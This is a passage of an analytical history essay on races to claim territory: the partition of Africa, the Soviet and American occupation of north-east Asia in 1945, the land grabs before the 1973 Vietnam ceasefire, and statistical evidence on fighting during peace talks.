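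In J. A. Hobson's 1902 account, rivals matter much less. He argued that industrial countries produced more than their own people could afford to buy, which left owners with surplus capital. In his view, these owners pushed governments to take new territory where they could invest it. If he was right, a lot of money should have gone to the new colonies, but most British overseas investment went to the Americas, Australasia and India. Southern Africa, with its gold and diamonds, fits Hobson's theory much better than the rest of the continent does.

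P. J. Cain and A. G. Hopkins, in *British Imperialism* (1993), also emphasise money, but they focus on the financiers of the City of London and the officials who shared their background. This fits southern Africa and Egypt, where British bondholders had a lot to lose. It explains less about West Africa, where the City had invested little. Hopkins's work on that region, which UNESCO quotes, considers how each African economy coped with the end of the Atlantic slave trade. Where rulers had found other income and kept order, he attributes partition to outside pressure, such as merchants' demands and Anglo-French rivalry. Where they had not, he gives more weight to conflict inside African states.

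These accounts explain better than preclusion why a power wanted a particular place, but preclusion better explains why so many powers took so many places within about fifteen years, including some for which they had no immediate use. Preclusion also requires a rival that seems to want territory for some other reason. Britain could fear a French port in West Africa only because France, or at least some French officers and merchants, seemed to want one.

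### When conquest became cheaper

Europeans may also have come when they did because conquest had become easier. Bolt (2016), in *The Partitioning of Africa*, writes that quinine made a European presence on the western coast possible by greatly reducing deaths from tropical disease. She adds that better ironworking gave Europeans stronger and cheaper weapons. Steamers carried troops and supplies up the rivers. According to UNESCO, the new breech-loading rifles fired about ten times as fast as the muskets most African armies had stockpiled.

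Lower costs can bring expansion forward even without a race. In the settlement example from Oklahoma, halving the cost of settling brings settlement forward by ln 2/0.03, or about 23 years, for both the racers and a secure owner. If one European power had held an exclusive right to Africa, it too would have moved inland sooner once quinine and better rifles were available.

The dates of Europe's technological advances only partly fit the timing of the Scramble. European expeditions were using quinine on the Niger by the 1850s, a generation earlier. UNESCO counts the Maxim machine gun among Europe's advantages in 1880, but Hiram Maxim built the first one in 1884, after the rush had begun. The gun mattered more in the conquests of the 1890s. By UNESCO's count, more than 20,000 Sudanese died in battle when Britain retook the Sudan. African rulers could buy modern weapons too, and Menelik II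 of Ethiopia bought enough to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

### Did the colonies pay?

For Britain, the standard study is *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986) by Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback, who used the accounts of several hundred companies along with government budgets from 1860 to 1912. They found that investments in the empire earned more than investments at home until about the mid-1880s and less after that, and that British taxpayers paid most of the cost of defending the empire. They concluded that the empire transferred money from middle-class taxpayers to richer investors, and that Britain as a whole probably did not profit.

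Those results cover the whole empire, and the new African colonies were only a small part of it, so they don't show whether the Scramble lost money. Low returns could be a sign of rent dissipation, but returns would also be low if the land was poor and the claimants had been too hopeful.

The value of a claim made to keep a rival out is even harder to assess. A colony that lost Britain money every year might still have been worth having if a French colony in the same place would have shut out British trade, and nobody can observe how much that lost trade would have cost. Leopold did make a fortune from his Congo state, which came close to bankruptcy before demand for rubber rose in the 1890s. His agents then forced people to collect rubber, taking hostages and killing those who refused.

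### Why the rivals did not fight one another

The European powers rushed to claim African land between 1880 and 1900 but fought no war with each other over it. (The war that began in 1899 was between Britain and the Boer republics of southern Africa.) In Fearon's bargaining model, a war between Britain and France would have done each far more harm than a stretch of savanna was worth, so both would have accepted many possible borders rather than fight. The historian F. H. Hinsley, as summarised by UNESCO, thinks European governments came so close to war over the Balkans in 1878 that they shifted their rivalry to Africa and Asia, and then divided Africa to keep the peace in Europe.

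The powers still had to choose among many possible borders. Paine and colleagues argue that treaties with African rulers helped them choose. The powers accepted that whoever held a recognised treaty with a ruler was entitled to all the land under that ruler, so each claim had a limit that a rival could check. Historical frontiers, most of them belonging to African states, directly affected 66 of the continent's 107 borders. The powers also used rivers and lakes, and drew straight lines mainly through deserts.

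Britain and France first drew the border between present-day Nigeria and Niger without knowing the extent of the Sokoto Caliphate, whose territory it was meant to follow. The Royal Niger Company, a British trading firm, signed a treaty with Sokoto in 1885. In 1890 France agreed that Britain should have whatever "fairly belongs" to Sokoto, and the two governments drew a straight line from the Niger River to Lake Chad. French officials later learned that Maradi and Zinder, both south of the desert, lay outside the caliphate. In 1904 Britain accepted a new line that left them to France.

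Governments could also offer territory outside Africa to settle claims within it. In 1890 Britain gave Germany Heligoland, a small island in the North Sea, as part of a settlement over East Africa. Like the occupation zones in East Asia in August 1945, these agreements set where each side would stop before their forces met.

Germany and Italy had accepted the upper Nile as British in treaties of the early 1890s, but France had not. Marchand occupied Fashoda before the British arrived, but his position was weak. His 130 soldiers had taken two years to get there from the coast, while Kitchener had more than ten times as many and a supply line along the river. The British navy was also much stronger than the French, and French ministers were worried about Germany. Britain could refuse to compromise because France could not risk a war over a ruined fort.

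### The people outside the bargain

The European powers avoided fighting each other by agreeing on borders, but they still conquered Africans. No African ruler sat among the delegates at Berlin. The signatories promised in Article 6 of the Act to watch over the "preservation of the native tribes" in the Congo basin, but created no means of enforcing this against Leopold.

Many rulers had signed treaties with Europeans, but often had not agreed to give up what the Europeans later claimed. UNESCO writes that they "purportedly" gave up sovereignty in return for protection, and objects to calling them collaborators. In its view, they wanted allies who could help them keep their independence or recover it from African rivals. The partition treaties between European powers weakened that strategy. While Britain and France were competing, a ruler could threaten to turn from one to the other. After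 France accepted Britain's claim to Sokoto in 1890, the caliph had much less to bargain with, and British troops conquered the caliphate in the early 1900s.

Other rulers lost their thrones. Britain exiled Prempeh of Asante to the Seychelles, and France sent Queen Ranavalona III of Madagascar to Algeria. Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, died after fleeing the forces of Cecil Rhodes's company.

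The way the powers settled borders tended to keep centralised states whole but did little for peoples without a single ruler, because no one treaty could cover them all. The major Yoruba states ended up together in Nigeria, while France got part of western Yorubaland. The powers later discussed moving a border that divided the Ewe between what are now Ghana and Togo, but decided against it. According to Paine and his co-authors, quoted by ZME Science, African colonial borders fit ethnic geography less well than borders elsewhere and often split groups between countries.

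Ethiopia did better because it won a war. In 1891 European governments ignored Menelik's claims and treated his country as part of Italy's sphere of influence. After his victory in 1896, Italy, Britain and France recognised Ethiopia's independence and signed border treaties that gave him much of the disputed land.

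## East Asia in August 1945

In August 1945 the Soviet Union and the United States settled who would occupy most of north-east Asia in about three weeks, whereas the European powers had taken about twenty years to divide Africa. The two countries were allies and neither meant to fight the other, but both expected Japan's surrender to determine who controlled which territory. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argued in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that Stalin was hurrying to enter the war before Japan surrendered, while Truman was hurrying to force a surrender before the Soviets entered. Several historians of the period agree with him about Stalin but not about Truman.

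### What Yalta promised

At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin agreed to join the war against Japan two or three months after Germany surrendered. In return, Roosevelt and Churchill promised him the Kuril Islands, southern Sakhalin, a lease on the naval base at Port Arthur, special rights in the port of Dairen, and a share in running Manchuria's railways. Outer Mongolia, a Soviet client state that China claimed, would keep its status. The terms on Mongolia, the ports and the railways needed the consent of the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, who was not at Yalta.

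An agreed division normally gives the parties less reason to race, but Stalin had to attack Japan to get his share. If Japan surrendered first, he would have a weaker claim and no troops in Manchuria. The American historian Richard Frank agrees with Hasegawa on this point in *Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa*, writing that Stalin would never have done anything that threatened to end the war before his armies could attack.

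Japan helped Stalin gain time. It still had a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union and spent July asking Moscow to mediate a peace. Stalin delayed his answer while trains carried his troops east. Hasegawa, in *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, counts both the delay and the troop movements as part of the race.

Stalin had earlier said he would enter the war only after reaching an agreement with China, but he entered without one. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between W. A. Harriman and Stalin* (1945) records that he was still discussing the railways, Dairen and Port Arthur with the American ambassador on 8 August, the day the Soviet Union declared war. China signed the agreement on 14 August, the day Japan accepted the Allied terms.

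### Two timetables

The United States detonated the first atomic bomb in the *Trinity* test on 16 July, the day before the Potsdam conference opened outside Berlin. On 17 July Stalin told Truman that he would enter the war on 15 August. An American bomber destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and Soviet troops crossed into Manchuria just after midnight on 9 August. American Heritage infers from the change of date that Hiroshima made Stalin hurry.

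The change was probably smaller than that comparison suggests, because the date Stalin gave an ally may not have been the one his army was planning for. By early August the Soviets planned to attack on about the 11th. On the afternoon of 7 August, Stalin signed an order to attack at the start of 9 August, Far Eastern time, about two days earlier than planned. The timing fits Hasegawa's thesis well, although 8 August was also the deadline Stalin had accepted at Yalta, exactly three months after Germany's surrender.

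Two days could have mattered a great deal. Japan made its first, conditional offer to surrender on 10 August, so a Soviet attack on the 11th might have come after the offer. But if the attack prompted the offer, as Hasegawa believes, attacking later might only have delayed it.

The American timetable shows less sign of haste. In April, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that the first bomb should be ready about 1 August (document in Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). The order of 25 July allowed the air force to use it after about 3 August, and bad weather then delayed the bombing until the 6th, a few days later than Groves had forecast. Commanders did bring the Nagasaki bombing forward from 11 to 9 August, but only because forecasters expected bad weather. These dates can't rule out a race, since a project already working at full speed has little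 room to speed up, but evidence for an American race has to come from somewhere other than the date of the bombing.

In May 1945, Truman told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, that he wanted to delay the Potsdam conference until July, when the atomic test would be over. Gar Alperovitz, who argues that Truman used the bomb partly to intimidate the Soviet Union, cites this as evidence. Robert Maddox and others deny that the dates of the conference and the test were connected in the way he suggests.

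The Soviet Union attacked in Manchuria with about 1.6 million men, over 5,000 combat aircraft and over 5,000 armoured vehicles, by Frank's count. Japan's Kwantung Army had plenty of men, but they were badly trained and equipped, and Japanese staff officers rated its combat power as equal to fewer than seven divisions. The Soviet Union later counted about 12,000 of its soldiers dead in the campaign, while estimates of Japanese battle deaths run from about 21,000 to 84,000. Frank cites estimates that another 300,000 to 500,000 Japanese, including civilians, died afterwards in Soviet captivity.

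### Was Truman racing too?

Hasegawa's case against Truman concerns the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, which demanded that Japan surrender. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had drafted a version that let Japan keep its emperor as a constitutional monarch. Hasegawa argues that Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, removed this promise because they wanted Japan to refuse. A refusal would justify using the bomb, which might end the war before the Soviet Union joined it and without a bloody invasion.

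Hasegawa's evidence includes how Truman and Byrnes treated Stalin over the Potsdam Declaration. Byrnes gave the text to the press before he sent it to the Soviet delegation, and Truman turned down Stalin's request to sign it. The National Archives of the United Kingdom attributes the missing signature to the neutrality pact between the Soviet Union and Japan, but the pact can't be the full explanation if Stalin asked to sign. Hasegawa also quotes Stimson's diary for 23 July, which records Truman saying that he would issue the declaration as soon as he knew the day of the bombing. When the two men discussed Stalin's recent expansion, Truman seemed to Stimson to be relying heavily on the bomb.

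The diary of the navy secretary, James Forrestal, provides more direct evidence. On 28 July he recorded that Byrnes was very anxious to finish with Japan before the Russians got in, and had Dairen and Port Arthur particularly in mind. So at least one senior American wanted to win a race, but the entry doesn't show that Truman removed the promise or used the bomb for that reason.

Frank thinks the case for a plot is a weak inference, and his argument is the stronger one. No document records Truman or Byrnes stating the reasoning that Hasegawa attributes to them. On 18 July, the military chiefs themselves recommended dropping the promise. Their advisers feared that some Japanese would read it as a threat to depose Hirohito, and that militarists might later use it to bring back emperor worship. The timing also weakens Hasegawa's case. Truman and Byrnes were already considering the change by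 17 July, but Hasegawa himself says the bomb began to influence American decisions only after a detailed report of the test arrived on 21 July.

American officials had another reason to drop the promise. Their codebreakers were reading the telegrams between Japan's foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, and his ambassador in Moscow. The ambassador advised surrendering on the single condition that the imperial house survive, and Togo rejected the advice. An American official who read the exchange could reasonably conclude that the promise would not bring surrender. Hasegawa agrees that it would not have brought surrender before Hiroshima.

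D. M. Giangreco is one of two critics who object to how Hasegawa uses his sources. In a letter published by History News Network as *Did Truman Really Oppose the Soviet Union's Decision to Enter the War*, he shows that Hasegawa cut about 50 words from Truman's diary entry for 17 July. The cut makes Truman seem to call Stalin's plan to enter the war "dynamite", but in the full entry the word introduces Stalin's wish to remove Franco and divide up Italy's colonies. Giangreco also disputes Hasegawa's reading of Truman's announcement of the Soviet declaration of war as a sign of profound disappointment, noting that reporters saw Truman smiling and relaxed. This point is weaker, since Truman could have been disappointed and still smiled at reporters.

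The historian Sadao Asada objects that any race lasted "a mere two weeks", too short to support a whole book. Hasegawa replies that a short race is still a race. He is right about that, and Stalin had been moving troops for months. Asada's better objection is that the background to the Potsdam Declaration and the passage from Stimson do not establish that Truman was racing.

Even if Truman wanted to shut the Soviet Union out, that wish may have changed little. Barton Bernstein, whose work Burr summarises, finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Frank believes anyone who could have been president in 1945 would have used it, given what intelligence showed about Japan's preparations against an invasion. Stimson's diary for 23 July also records that General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, pointed out that Soviet troops could march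 into Manchuria even if Japan had already surrendered to the United States.

### Why Japan surrendered

No claimant in Africa could end the Scramble alone, but in 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union could each help bring about the turning point they were preparing for. The dispute over why Japan surrendered is therefore also about which of them determined when it did. The Japan Times (2005) summarises Hasegawa's view: Japan would have fought on despite the bombs if the Soviets had not attacked, and would have surrendered soon after the Soviet attack even without the bombs. If so, Stalin's attack hastened the end of a war he needed to continue in order to take more territory.

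Hasegawa relies heavily on the order of events. After Hiroshima, the six men who ran Japan's war did not meet to discuss the Allied terms until 9 August, when Soviet troops had entered Manchuria and Japan had lost its hope of Soviet mediation. Asada answers that Hiroshima had already shocked Hirohito, and that on 7 August Togo had proposed accepting the terms. The source for Togo's proposal is commentary by an archivist who edited a collection of documents, and Hasegawa points out that none of the documents in the relevant chapter confirms it. Togo was also still pressing his ambassador on 7 August for Moscow's answer on mediation. Japanese officials destroyed many records before the occupation began, so historians may never settle the point.

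Frank separates the decision to surrender from the armed forces' obedience to it. He thinks the bombs did more than Soviet entry to cause the decision. The army planned to make an invasion so bloody that the United States would negotiate. Soviet entry did not defeat that plan, because the Soviet Union had few ships to land an army in Japan. The chief of the army general staff told Hirohito on 10 August that Soviet entry had not defeated the plan. But the bombs meant that the United States might not need to invade.

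Soviet entry mattered more for getting the armed forces to obey the order to surrender. Commanders in China and South-East Asia, who led a quarter to a third of Japan's soldiers, at first refused. Hirohito's public announcement on 15 August mentioned the atomic bomb but not the Soviet Union, while his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet Union but not the bomb. Frank thinks he fitted the reason to the audience, since officers in Asia had more cause to worry about the Soviet army. This seems sensible, but it makes both statements poor evidence of why Hirohito surrendered, because he may have chosen the reason he gave the public to suit them too.

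### A line across Korea

Korea had been a Japanese colony since 1910, and the Allies had no agreement on who would occupy which part of it. Late on 10 August, after Japan's first offer to surrender, officials in Washington gave two army colonels, Dean Rusk and Charles Bonesteel, about half an hour to find a line. Soviet troops were about to enter the north-east of the country, and the nearest American troops were on Okinawa, about 600 miles away. The colonels chose the 38th parallel, which divides Korea roughly in half, because it left the capital, Seoul, on the American side.

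The line went into *General Order No. 1*, which specified the Allied commander to whom Japanese forces in each area should surrender. The United States had no troops in Korea to make Stalin accept it. In his reply, *Draft Message from Joseph Stalin to Harry S. Truman* (Stalin, 1945), he raised no objection to most of the order and asked for two changes, neither about Korea. Soviet troops then stopped at the parallel, although the Americans did not land until 8 September.

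The Americans clearly drew the line in haste. We can only guess why Stalin accepted it. He may have hoped that giving way in Korea would help him get a share of Japan itself, or he may have thought half of Korea was enough. Frank thinks the Soviet army would probably have overrun the whole country if the war had gone on for several more weeks.

### The Kurils and Hokkaido

Stalin asked for two changes. He wanted Japanese forces in all the Kurils, the chain between Hokkaido and Kamchatka, to surrender to Soviet troops, as the Yalta agreement implied. He also asked for the northern half of Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island, down to a line from Kushiro to Rumoi and including both towns. The Yalta agreement did not mention Hokkaido. Stalin explained that Japan had occupied the Soviet Far East after the First World War and that Russian opinion would be offended if Soviet troops occupied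 no part of Japan proper.

On 18 August, Truman agreed to Stalin's request for the Kurils but asked for an American air base there. He refused the request for Hokkaido because he had arranged for General Douglas MacArthur to accept the surrender on all of Japan's main islands (Truman, 1945, *Translation of Message from Harry S. Truman to Joseph Stalin*).

Soviet troops had already landed on Shumshu, the northernmost of the Kurils, that morning. Stalin had ordered the Kuril operation only after Japan accepted the Allied terms, which makes it the clearest case of Soviet haste in these weeks. He had been promised the islands, but the draft of General Order No. 1 omitted them, and he did not wait for Truman to correct it.

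About 8,000 Soviet troops landed on Shumshu with little heavy equipment. Frank, following Hasegawa, says the Japanese division there stopped the attack and was poised to crush it. Its superiors ordered it to stop fighting because they feared a victory would wreck the surrender everywhere else. Soviet figures give about 1,500 Soviet and 1,000 Japanese casualties. According to a Soviet report in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1945), the mass surrender in the northern Kurils began on the morning of 23 August. Soviet troops took the last of the southern islands in early September, a few days after Japan formally surrendered.

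Rivals could keep seizing territory after Japan announced its surrender because the fighting did not stop at once. Hirohito made the announcement on 15 August, but the ceasefire order to the armed forces did not go out until the 17th, and Japanese troops on Sakhalin did not get orders to surrender until the 26th. Hasegawa calls the two-day delay in the ceasefire order inexplicable and says it gave the Soviet Union an excuse to keep advancing. Frank thinks the government waited because it feared the army would disobey. Whatever the reason, a transition that takes more than two weeks gives rivals time to seize more territory, as the fighting before negotiated ceasefires also shows.

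Soviet commanders kept preparing to land on Hokkaido after Truman had refused. On 19 August Aleksandr Novikov, the head of the air force, demanded a plan by midnight for supporting the landing from the air (*Order by Aleksandr Novikov to the Commander of the 9th Air Army*, 1945). On 21 August Aleksandr Vasilevsky, the commander in the Far East, was still ordering preparations (*Order by Aleksandr Vasilevsky to Aleksandr Novikov*, 1945). The next day Stalin told Truman that he and his colleagues had not expected such an answer, and he objected to the request for an air base (*Message to H. Truman (Correspondence Vol. 2, No. 365)*, 1945). That day the Soviet command told its forces to hold off on the landing. An order of 27 August banned ships and aircraft from going near Hokkaido, to avoid conflict with the Allies.

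That order is good evidence that Stalin did not want a quarrel with the United States over Hokkaido, but he may have had other reasons for it. The landing on Shumshu had gone badly. The Japanese commander in the north, Higuchi, was ready to resist Soviet landings even after the surrender, according to The Japan Times (2022). Stalin also knew that the United States had an atomic bomb and he did not, though this reason does not appear in any of the Soviet orders described here.

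Truman was in a good position to refuse because no Soviet soldier had landed yet. If a Soviet division had already held Rumoi, he would have faced a fait accompli.

### Why Stalin hurried to Berlin

In Germany the Allies had drawn the lines well in advance, agreeing on occupation zones in September 1944 and confirming them at Yalta. Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone, but the Allies would divide the city among themselves. American troops reached the river Elbe on 11 April 1945, and the nearest were soon about 50 miles from Berlin. General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander in the west, did not send them on. One of his generals, Omar Bradley, guessed that taking the city would cause 100,000 casualties and thought this a lot for a place the Americans would have to hand over.

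When the fighting stopped, American troops held a large area inside the future Soviet zone of Germany, in places more than 100 miles deep. Churchill wanted to keep it to bargain with. Truman refused, and in early July the Americans withdrew while Western garrisons moved into their sectors of Berlin. Soviet troops likewise kept to their line in Korea, though nobody could have stopped them from taking more land. Both governments expected to get something by keeping to the lines, so these cases don't show that a line would hold if one side had nothing to lose by crossing it.

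Stalin raced for Berlin. On 1 April he told Eisenhower that the city had lost its strategic importance and that the main Soviet offensive would probably come in the second half of May. The same day, he met the two marshals who would take the city and had them compete to reach it first. They attacked on 16 April, and about 80,000 Soviet and Polish soldiers died or went missing in just over three weeks.

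The false date shows that he wanted to hide his haste. His reasons for hurrying are less certain. He had been accusing his allies of negotiating with German commanders behind his back, and he may have feared that German troops would let the Americans into Berlin. He could not have known from zones on a map whether the Americans would later leave. Capturing the enemy's capital also brought prestige that the allies could not divide by agreement.

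Don't Know Much (2026), a popular history site, adds that one of Stalin's motives was to seize German atomic scientists and tons of uranium held in a Berlin laboratory. This motive can't explain the whole offensive, but it is consistent with the location of Germany's main physics institute. The institute was in Dahlem, in the sector set aside for the Americans, so Soviet teams had to take what they wanted before the Americans arrived.

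The Americans did much the same. In March they bombed a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Groves later said the purpose was to keep it from the Soviet Union. In April they removed about 1,100 tons of uranium ore from Stassfurt, and before they handed over Nordhausen they shipped out parts for about a hundred V-2 rockets. Both towns were in the Soviet zone. The agreement had settled who would get the land, but both armies could still compete for anything they could carry away.

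## Vietnam in January 1973 and the fighting before ceasefires

The Paris agreement on Vietnam set the ceasefire for 8 a.m. Saigon time on 28 January 1973, and both sides knew the time several days in advance. When Japan announced its surrender, by contrast, nobody had fixed when fighting would stop, so Soviet troops could keep taking territory. Around the date of the Vietnam ceasefire, Communist forces attacked more than 400 South Vietnamese hamlets. The South Vietnamese army drove them out of nearly all of these within two weeks, but had to keep fighting after the ceasefire to do so.

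### A ceasefire in place

In a *ceasefire in place*, each army stops where it stands instead of withdrawing to an agreed line. The United States had 60 days to take its remaining troops home. The negotiators did not require North Vietnamese troops to leave the South, where the American negotiator, Henry Kissinger, thought there were about 145,000.

Most of South Vietnam had no front line. Nguyen Van Thieu's government held the cities and most of the main roads, while Communist forces held much of the thinly populated west and pockets elsewhere. An international commission would supervise the truce. Thieu's government and the Communist-led Provisional Revolutionary Government were supposed to work out later which areas each controlled and then organise elections. Whichever side was in a hamlet on 28 January would therefore have a claim to its land and perhaps to its voters. Thieu wanted South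 Vietnamese flags on every building.

### The attempt in October 1972

Communist forces had already tried this in October 1972. On 8 October North Vietnam made a new proposal in Paris and insisted on a settlement by the end of the month. In mid-October its troops began attacking across the South to gain land and people. In the Mekong Delta, many large units split into small groups to cover as much ground as possible, and the South Vietnamese defeated them one after another. Le Gro (1985), in *Vietnam*, an official US Army history by an officer who served in Saigon, estimates that the communists probably lost more than 5,000 soldiers in the delta that month. By the end of October counterattacks had undone nearly all their gains, and the talks broke down.

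This failure is good evidence that the expected ceasefire caused the attacks. The ceasefire was delayed by three months, and the Communists attacked again three months later. Captured documents and prisoners also described a plan for general attacks just before the new date. At the end of December, Communist units in the region around Saigon had less than 30% of their normal strength, and without a deadline their commanders would probably have rested them.

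Those commanders had learned to attack closer to the ceasefire. If everyone stops fighting on time, an attacker keeps a captured hamlet only if the ceasefire begins before the defender can retake it. In October the attackers had started about two weeks early, which gave the South Vietnamese plenty of time to counterattack. In January, in the Central Highlands, they waited until the night of the 26th to move into the hamlets. The South Vietnamese would then have to counterattack after the ceasefire had begun, in front of international inspectors.

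### Landgrab 73

American officers called the January campaign *Landgrab 73*. It lasted from about 23 January to 3 February and followed a similar pattern in most regions. Regular units attacked bases and cut roads to keep the South Vietnamese army busy, while local units entered the hamlets, raised flags and waited for the inspectors. Some troops in the delta had orders to use few heavy weapons so that they would look like local guerrillas. Around Saigon, the attackers seem to have avoided terrorism for fear of antagonising people. But in most places the inhabitants left when the attackers arrived and came back after government troops had driven the attackers out.

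In the region around Saigon, Communist forces contested 144 hamlets at some point between 23 and 29 January, compared with 96 in October. They still held 14 on 3 February and none by 7 February. In the delta they attacked at least 125 hamlets but never contested more than 20 at once. Nationwide, Le Gro counted 23 of the more than 400 hamlets as still in dispute on 9 February. *The Second Civil War, 1973–1975* (2024), a chapter in a history of the war, reports that the South Vietnamese had retaken every hamlet by 7 February, but Le Gro gives that date only for the Saigon region. Nobody seems to have counted the hamlets the attackers occupied, since the American reports recorded attacks and disputes over control.

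The casualty figures are less reliable. Le Gro puts Communist deaths between 28 January and 9 February at over 5,000, based on records from the American headquarters in Saigon. That total may be too high, because American body counts in Vietnam often were and because he reports over 2,000 killed but only 41 captured in the Saigon region. He gives no total for South Vietnamese losses, though *The Second Civil War, 1973–1975* describes heavy casualties on both sides.

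South Vietnam was also trying to improve its position. From mid-January its troops attacked up the Saigon River and across the delta, partly to disrupt the offensive they expected. These attacks probably saved the provincial capital of Tay Ninh. The Communists seem to have wanted Tay Ninh as a seat for the Provisional Revolutionary Government, but they ended up with only weak local units to send against it.

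Each side also seized a port at the last moment. Hours before the ceasefire, South Vietnamese marines and armoured troops broke through to Cua Viet, a small river port near the northern front, but the North Vietnamese army drove them out over the next few days. On 27 January Communist troops captured Sa Huynh, a fishing port on the government's only north–south highway. The South Vietnamese retook it by 16 February, according to Le Gro, or after almost a month of fighting, according to *The Second Civil War, 1973–1975*. This outraged the Communists, who had held the port when the ceasefire began at 8 a.m. on 28 January. If both armies had stopped fighting then, South Vietnam would have kept Cua Viet, and the Communists would have kept Sa Huynh and many of the hamlets.

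Communist officials, at least in the centre of the country, had expected the inspectors to be in place by then, but the teams had not yet deployed. Le Gro doubts that the inspectors would have made much difference. He also blames the attackers for spreading small units over so many places that none could hold out for long. This would have mattered less if the truce had worked, since a unit that arrived on the 26th would have had to hold out for only two days. One of the few lasting gains was Duc Co, a camp near the Cambodian border that Communist troops took on 21 January, a week before the ceasefire. Le Gro thinks it fell more because the South Vietnamese army had overextended itself than because the attackers were strong.

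South Vietnam remained insecure even after stopping the land grab. Thieu ordered his commanders to hold all their ground, which tied the army down in fixed defences. In Hanoi, the party leader Le Duan cited South Vietnam's fighting after the ceasefire as a reason to plan a new offensive. His complaint was partly true, but he was determined to conquer the South anyway. The local Communist units never recovered from their losses, but this made little difference in 1975, when regular divisions from the North won the war.

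### Enhance Plus

Article 7 of the agreement also barred both South Vietnamese parties from bringing in new arms, but let each replace, piece for piece, whatever it lost, wore out or used up. This set a deadline for adding to either party's stock. If the United States delivered a helicopter on 27 January, it could replace it whenever it crashed, but delivering the same helicopter two days later as an addition to the fleet would break the agreement.

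In 1972 the United States was replacing South Vietnam's losses from that spring's offensive through a programme called *Enhance*, which officials sped up because they expected a ceasefire to limit deliveries. In October they added *Enhance Plus*, mainly to expand the air force. An official memorandum published by the State Department gave it priority over everything except supporting American and South Vietnamese forces in combat. The United States delivered nearly 5,000 short tons by air and 100,000 by sea between 23 October, when the first cargo plane landed at Saigon, and 12 December, when the last shipment arrived. Le Gro's list for the two programmes adds up to 685 aircraft, some of them exchanges for older types. The list includes 118 F-5 fighters, which made up more than three quarters of South Vietnam's F-5 fleet afterwards.

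According to *Weapons ‘stampede’*, a newspaper report from November 1972, officials had planned to hand over C-130 transport planes only after training the crews, and tanks and artillery only when there were soldiers to use them. When they learned of the ban, they instead sent the equipment first and prepared to hire civilians to teach the Vietnamese how to operate it. Apparently they also asked for the ceasefire to wait until everything had arrived.

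The deadline brought equipment forward by months and added some that South Vietnam couldn't yet use. In January 1973 two of its three battalions of M48 tanks were still in training. American contractors employed over 5,000 Americans in the country, more than half of them on training programmes, mostly in aircraft maintenance. But South Vietnam would have received some of the equipment anyway, because it was already in the modernisation plans. The deliveries also helped Washington persuade Thieu, who had rejected the October draft.

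North Vietnam was sending tanks, guns and missiles south at the same time, but Le Gro thinks it was replacing its 1972 losses, not trying to get them in before the ban. An anti-aircraft missile regiment that reached Khe Sanh in January, probably by the 27th, may be an exception. North Vietnam kept sending supplies after the ban took effect, and on 5 February its high command ordered the unit that ran the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos, to deliver about 80,000 tons. American officials carefully accounted for their own later shipments as replacements.

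People hurry to beat a ban only if they expect to obey it or to suffer for breaking it. Companies stockpile chips before export controls for the same reason. Before the January 1973 ceasefire, North Vietnam's forces rushed to take hamlets, where they expected inspectors, but they had little reason to rush weapons down jungle roads that no inspector watched, even though the same agreement restricted both.

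### Kumsong and Debaltseve

A last-minute attack in Korea had a more lasting result. In November 1951 the negotiators had agreed that the existing front would become the demarcation line if they signed an armistice within 30 days. They missed the deadline, so the line would depend on where the front was when they signed.

By June 1953 the negotiators in Korea had settled almost all the terms of an armistice. The South Korean president, Syngman Rhee, opposed it and tried to wreck it by releasing some 27,000 North Korean prisoners. On 13 July Chinese armies attacked the South Korean divisions that held a bulge in the front near Kumsong and pushed them back several miles. Counterattacks recovered only part of the ground. The two sides signed the armistice on 27 July, and the demarcation line followed the new front.

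China gained ground at Kumsong just before the line became permanent, but it also attacked to punish Rhee and show him that his army could not fight on alone. Taking ground may not have been its main reason, and it might have attacked even if the line had already been fixed.

The second Minsk agreement, signed on 12 February 2015, set a ceasefire in eastern Ukraine for the start of 15 February. Ukrainian troops held Debaltseve, a railway junction that Russian forces and Russian-backed separatists had nearly surrounded. The separatists argued that the truce did not cover the town and kept attacking after the deadline. The Ukrainians withdrew on 18 February, and the separatists kept the town. The separatists had been trying to take Debaltseve since January, so the agreement did not cause the attack, but it may explain why they continued past the deadline.

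The Minsk agreement partly guarded against this sort of gain. It required the Ukrainian army to pull back its heavy weapons from the current front, but required the separatists to pull theirs back from the front of September 2014, when Debaltseve was on the Ukrainian side. The separatists still had reason to hurry despite the earlier date, because nobody was going to make them give the town back.

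Last-minute gains lasted at Kumsong and Debaltseve because the other side did not try to retake them after the truce began, whereas in Vietnam both armies tried to retake the ground they had lost.

### What the statistics can measure

These cases, like other famous scrambles, can't show how common a last-minute rush is. Statistical studies cover many more wars, but they address slightly different questions.

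The most relevant study of wars between states is Eric Min's *Words of War*, which uses data Min collected on battles and negotiations in 92 wars between 1823 and 2003. Its main model covers 36,834 days of war and estimates how the number of battles under way on a given day differs when the two sides are negotiating. The model compares days within the same war and controls for factors such as whether one side has recently been winning and whether a formal ceasefire is in force. It also controls for whether fighting had been rising or falling over the previous 60 days, because governments may start talking when a war is already winding down.

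He finds about 30% fewer battles during negotiations. The drop is 43% when the belligerents arrange the talks themselves, but only 6% when outsiders do, which can't be distinguished from zero. The model is a Poisson regression, in which a coefficient of *b* multiplies the expected number of battles by *e*^*b*, so the three percentages imply coefficients of about −0.36, −0.56 and −0.06.

Fighting can still surge in the last days before a truce, even if it falls on average during talks. Suppose that talks last 100 days, and that fighting runs at 70% of its usual level for the first 97 days and at double that usual level for the last three. The average is then 74% of the usual level, so the talks still appear to reduce fighting by 26%. The talks in Korea lasted two years, so the two weeks of fighting at Kumsong would hardly change the average.

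Min's measure also counts battles regardless of size, so one huge offensive may count the same as a small engagement, and a few hundred raids on hamlets may hardly register. The model has no variable for the number of days left before a ceasefire, but someone could add one because his data are daily.

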